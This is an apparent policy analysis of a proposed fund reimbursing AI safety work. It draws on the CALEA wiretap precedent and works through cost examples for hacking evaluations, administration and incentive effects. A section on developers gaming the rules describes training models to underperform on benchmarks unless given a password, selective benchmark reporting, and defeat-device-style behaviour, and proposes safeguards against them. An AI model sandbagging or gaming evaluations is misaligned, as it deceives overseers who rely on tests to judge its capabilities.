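In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required phone companies to keep their networks open to lawful surveillance as technology changed. The Act provided nearly $500 million to reimburse them for modifying equipment installed by 1 January 1995. *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2008) reports that the FBI spent about $452 million on software licences from equipment manufacturers, so that phone companies could get the software free, and only about $7.5 million on installing, activating and testing it.

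Buying centrally was sensible because the FBI expected volume discounts. But the manufacturers refused to provide adequate cost data, and the auditors could not say whether the price was reasonable. The FBI negotiated large reductions from the manufacturers' first offers, but a supplier that expects to negotiate may start with a high price.

Many phone companies then left the software switched off. An earlier audit, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004), found the software on 39 per cent of older landline switches, the machines that connect calls. The FBI estimated that companies had activated only 10 to 20 per cent of the landline software they had. If that estimate held for the older switches, surveillance features worked on 4 to 8 per cent of them, more than nine years after the law passed. The FBI thought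 the companies wanted too much money to activate the software, and three of the companies' estimates together exceeded the entire fund.

An AI fund that bought monitoring software could run into the same problem. The fund could hold back part of the price until the developer had switched the software on and the software had caught a planted test case.

Buying centrally can still save money when many developers need the same thing. The Home Office code lets the government develop shared systems for this reason. In the earlier evaluation example, the 78 hacking tasks cost $390,000 to build, so ten developers each building their own set would spend $3.9 million in total. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends that AI companies help pay for shared testing tools, but that the standards that define "safe" be funded only from outside the industry.

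### One evaluation, two payment methods

The same hacking tests, which have a unit price of about $76,500, can show how the payment method affects a developer's choices. Suppose a small developer tests its own model, and a test that follows the specification costs exactly the unit price.

Agent set-ups vary 33-fold in cost, so choosing a more expensive one could raise the developer's model fees from $6,240 to about $206,000 and the cost of the whole test to $276,200. Suppose the developer could use the records of these runs to train its next product, and would otherwise have paid $100,000 for similar data.

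It could also do a perfunctory test for about $5,900 by running each task once instead of eight times, reusing old tasks and spending five staff days instead of 30.

| Test | Cost ($) | Value of the data ($) | Developer's gain at actual cost ($) | Developer's gain at the unit price ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As specified | 76,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expensive set-up | 276,200 | 100,000 | 100,000 | −99,700 |
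| Perfunctory test | 5,900 | 0 | 0 | 70,600 |

If the fund reimburses actual cost, the developer gains $100,000 by choosing the expensive set-up, and the fund pays almost $200,000 more than it needed to. If the fund pays the unit price, the developer gains $70,600 by running the perfunctory test and probably also gets a more flattering result. If a model completes a task in one attempt out of ten, eight attempts have a 57 per cent chance of showing that it can do the task, compared with 10 per cent for a single attempt.

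The fund could instead pay actual cost up to a limit of $76,500. In this example, the developer would lose money on the expensive set-up and gain nothing from the perfunctory test. But the fund would have to check both the accounts and the test. A developer that found a cheaper way to run the full test would also have no financial reason to use it.

Fines would be a weak deterrent to cheating under a plain unit price. If the fund inspected one claim in ten and refused to pay cheats, it would also have to fine them about $629,000 each to make the perfunctory test unprofitable on average. Checking the run records for every claim would be more practical. Software can easily confirm whether a developer made 624 runs, though an expert would still have to judge whether the model had suitable tools.

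The developer has less control over the evaluation if the fund hires an outside evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that evaluators bid for each job with a detailed plan. The fund's administrator would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices, and would pay the evaluator only if it followed its plan or justified the changes. Overseers would review some of the finished work and could make an evaluator redo unsupported analysis at its own expense.

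An evaluator might still worry about losing future work or access if it writes a critical report, as Brundage and colleagues warn. They cite AEF-1, an AI evaluation standard that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

### How AI developers could game the rules

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how companies might avoid the EU AI Act while obeying its wording. Most of the strategies it describes are hypotheses, because the law was new and there were few real cases to study, but the paper supports them with examples from other industries. Chrysler, for instance, imported a 2001 vehicle as a passenger car to avoid a tax on light trucks, then removed the rear seats so that the vehicle counted as a light truck under more lenient environmental rules.

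An AI developer could also change a model's category. For example, it could train a large model and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the EU's computing threshold but performs nearly as well. It could spread training over many devices, which would make the total computation hard to measure. Or it could describe commercial work as research, which the Act exempts, and later use the results in products.

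If a fund pays a fixed sum for each regulated model, a developer may profit from having more of them, whereas under a law alone it saves money by having fewer. For example, if the fund pays $76,500 per model and testing a slightly altered version costs $20,000, a developer would make a profit of $565,000 by giving ten such versions separate names.

Developers could also tune the tests or the model to get the result they want. Yew and colleagues suggest that a developer might report only the benchmarks on which its model looks less capable, or train the model to underperform. They cite research in which a password in the prompt controlled how well GPT-4 and Claude did on a benchmark. They compare this with Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which reduced a car's emissions during official tests.

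Yew and colleagues recommend independent assessments and more precise technical standards. The table lists suggested safeguards for a fund, with rough costs based on the earlier examples.

| What the developer does | Safeguard | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Relabels product work as safety work | Pay only for listed tasks, with time records | About $300,000 a year if 100 staff spend two hours a month on records at $125 an hour; mixed work may get nothing |
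| Splits or renames a model | One payment per model family, plus another for each major change | Expert time to judge changes, and some risk of missing a dangerous one |
| Releases a small model taught by a large one | Count the large model's training too, and test the small model | $76,500 for each extra set of hacking tests |
| Suspends voluntary testing before the baseline year | Use a reference year that has already passed | Payment for some growth in testing that would have happened anyway |
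| Picks easy tests or trains the model for them | Secret tasks that the fund chooses and often replaces | A unit price of $232,500 if tasks last for only two models |
| Claims for a test that a business partner has also claimed for | A shared register of tested model versions | Staff to run it, and some loss of commercial secrecy |

Secret tasks would not catch a model that a developer had trained to underperform unless given a password. Evaluators could try to restore the hidden ability by training the model further, but they would need much deeper access. They should also check that the model the developer later releases is the one they tested.

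These safeguards can conflict. If the fund pays once per model family, a developer has less reason to split a model, but it gets no money for testing a small update that turns out to be dangerous. The fund could reserve some money to test updates that it selects at random.

### Checking security without exposing it

An itemised claim for security spending would help a thief as well as an auditor. The published wiretap audits omit the phone companies' cost estimates and the number of switches they upgraded, which protects the companies but prevents outsiders from checking the spending.

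One solution is to pay for a result instead of a list of equipment. An inspector could examine a data centre, confirm that it met an agreed security level, and tell the fund only that payment was due. If every certified site of the same size received the same amount, the payment would reveal very little about any site's defences. But a fixed payment is another unit price, so an owner that already met the standard would receive money without doing anything new.

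The inspectors would be attractive targets for spies because they would know the weaknesses of several sites. To reduce this risk, the fund could keep their notes on site and let each inspector see only part of a building, but it would then need more inspectors and have to pay for vetting all of them. Governments might also insist on inspectors from their own countries, and other members would then want an independent way to check those inspectors' work.

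*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* would also separate payment for evaluations from their results. The administrator would know that an evaluator had reached an agreed milestone but would not see the findings, because seeing them might affect its impartiality. The developer and the oversight body would receive the full findings. The paper acknowledges that there is no tested consensus on how much proprietary information to protect. Companies may refuse access if too little is protected, but too much protection could let them suppress bad results.

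### Keeping prices up to date

Leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. A price list that the fund revised once a year could be out of date for most of the models it covered. But the European Court of Auditors notes that grant recipients often find frequent changes confusing, and it calls for stable rules.

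The fund could keep the formula stable and update only the numbers that change quickly. For the hacking tests, it could base model fees on the developer's public prices on the day of the test. A developer can't easily inflate those prices because its customers pay them too. The fund could update staff rates once a year.

This price depends far more on how long the tasks remain useful than on model fees, so the fund should regularly check how many tasks new models can solve. It could also give each price an expiry date and, after that date, pay actual cost up to the old price until it sets a new one.

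Competitive bids would give the fund a current price for each job, but only if several evaluators could do the work. If only one organisation could run a large biological trial, it could charge almost any price.

### What the fund would cost to run

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), which considers compensation for harm caused by AI, points out that compensation schemes cost more than the money they pay out, because setting them up, running them and settling disputes also costs money. A fund for safety costs would have similar expenses.

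Suppose a small fund employs 15 people at $200,000 each, or $3 million a year. If it pays 20 small developers $76,500 each for one set of tests, its staff costs are almost twice the $1.53 million it distributes. If it distributes $120 million, the same staff costs would be only 2.5 per cent of the payments, although it would probably need more people.

Individual claims can be inefficient too. If the fund spends $15,000 checking a claim and the developer spends $10,000 preparing it, the two spend $25,000 to transfer $76,500 for one set of tests. To keep these costs to 10 per cent of a claim or less, the fund would have to refuse claims under $250,000, so a developer would need to combine at least four sets of tests in one claim. Reimbursing routine incident reports one by one would rarely make sense, since a report may cost less to write than the claim for it.

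An existing organisation could run the fund more cheaply, but it might not be independent. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a research fund of more than $10 million that AI companies and charities created in 2023. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has managed the fund directly since then. Industry management may be acceptable for research grants, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that companies have no role in governing the administrator of an evaluation fund.

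### Could payment make things worse?

Paying every developer a fixed price treats early and late adopters equally, but it also funds tests that some of them would have done anyway. Suppose ten small developers qualify and six of them would test their models without help. Paying all ten costs $765,000 and produces four extra tests, at $191,250 each. Paying only the four that would not otherwise test would cost $306,000, but it would reward them for waiting, and the other six might stop testing before the next duty took effect. The higher cost is easier to justify for a new duty that few developers have adopted, and the fund should stop paying for the work once most developers do it.

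Paying one company for safety work can also lead others to do less. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides an AI model and several firms build products on it. Suppose a firm wants 100 units of safety work in total. If the provider's work is worth 40 units to the firm, the firm adds 60. If a subsidy raises the provider's contribution to 60, the firm cuts its own to 40, and the total stays the same. In this situation, subsidising the firms would raise the total.

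Tsoy also finds that audits and fines can increase safety spending without a subsidy, although they reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI. This supports the objection that a fund may pay for duties that companies would have accepted at their own expense. However, the model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. It may not apply to tests for weapons knowledge, which a business such as a travel agency with a chatbot would be unlikely to run.

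A grant can also free up a developer's own money for training more capable models, and the effect on safety may depend on which developer receives the grant. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models subsidies to competing developers. In its model, subsidising a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals often improves overall safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more concerned often reduces it. A fund would struggle to tell these two kinds of developer apart, especially if developers knew that appearing concerned could bring them money.

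Even paying companies to report hazards can make accidents more likely. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models two competing companies, one of which decides whether to report a hazard. If that company would lose little from an accident, it reports too rarely, and a limited subsidy can reduce the risk. If it would lose enough, any subsidy within the range the model covers makes an accident more likely. A fund might reduce this danger by paying only for confidential reports to a regulator, but it would then have to rely on the regulator to warn others when necessary.

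The wiretap law shows how a promise to pay for compliance can weaken the duty to comply. Phone companies counted as compliant on their older equipment unless the government agreed to pay for the changes, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The industry also sued over which equipment qualified, and the case lasted more than two years. An AI developer with a similar exemption could postpone security work while it argued about the price. The duty should therefore apply from a fixed date, whether or not the fund has paid. The fund could advance part of the money to small developers that cannot cover the costs until they are reimbursed.
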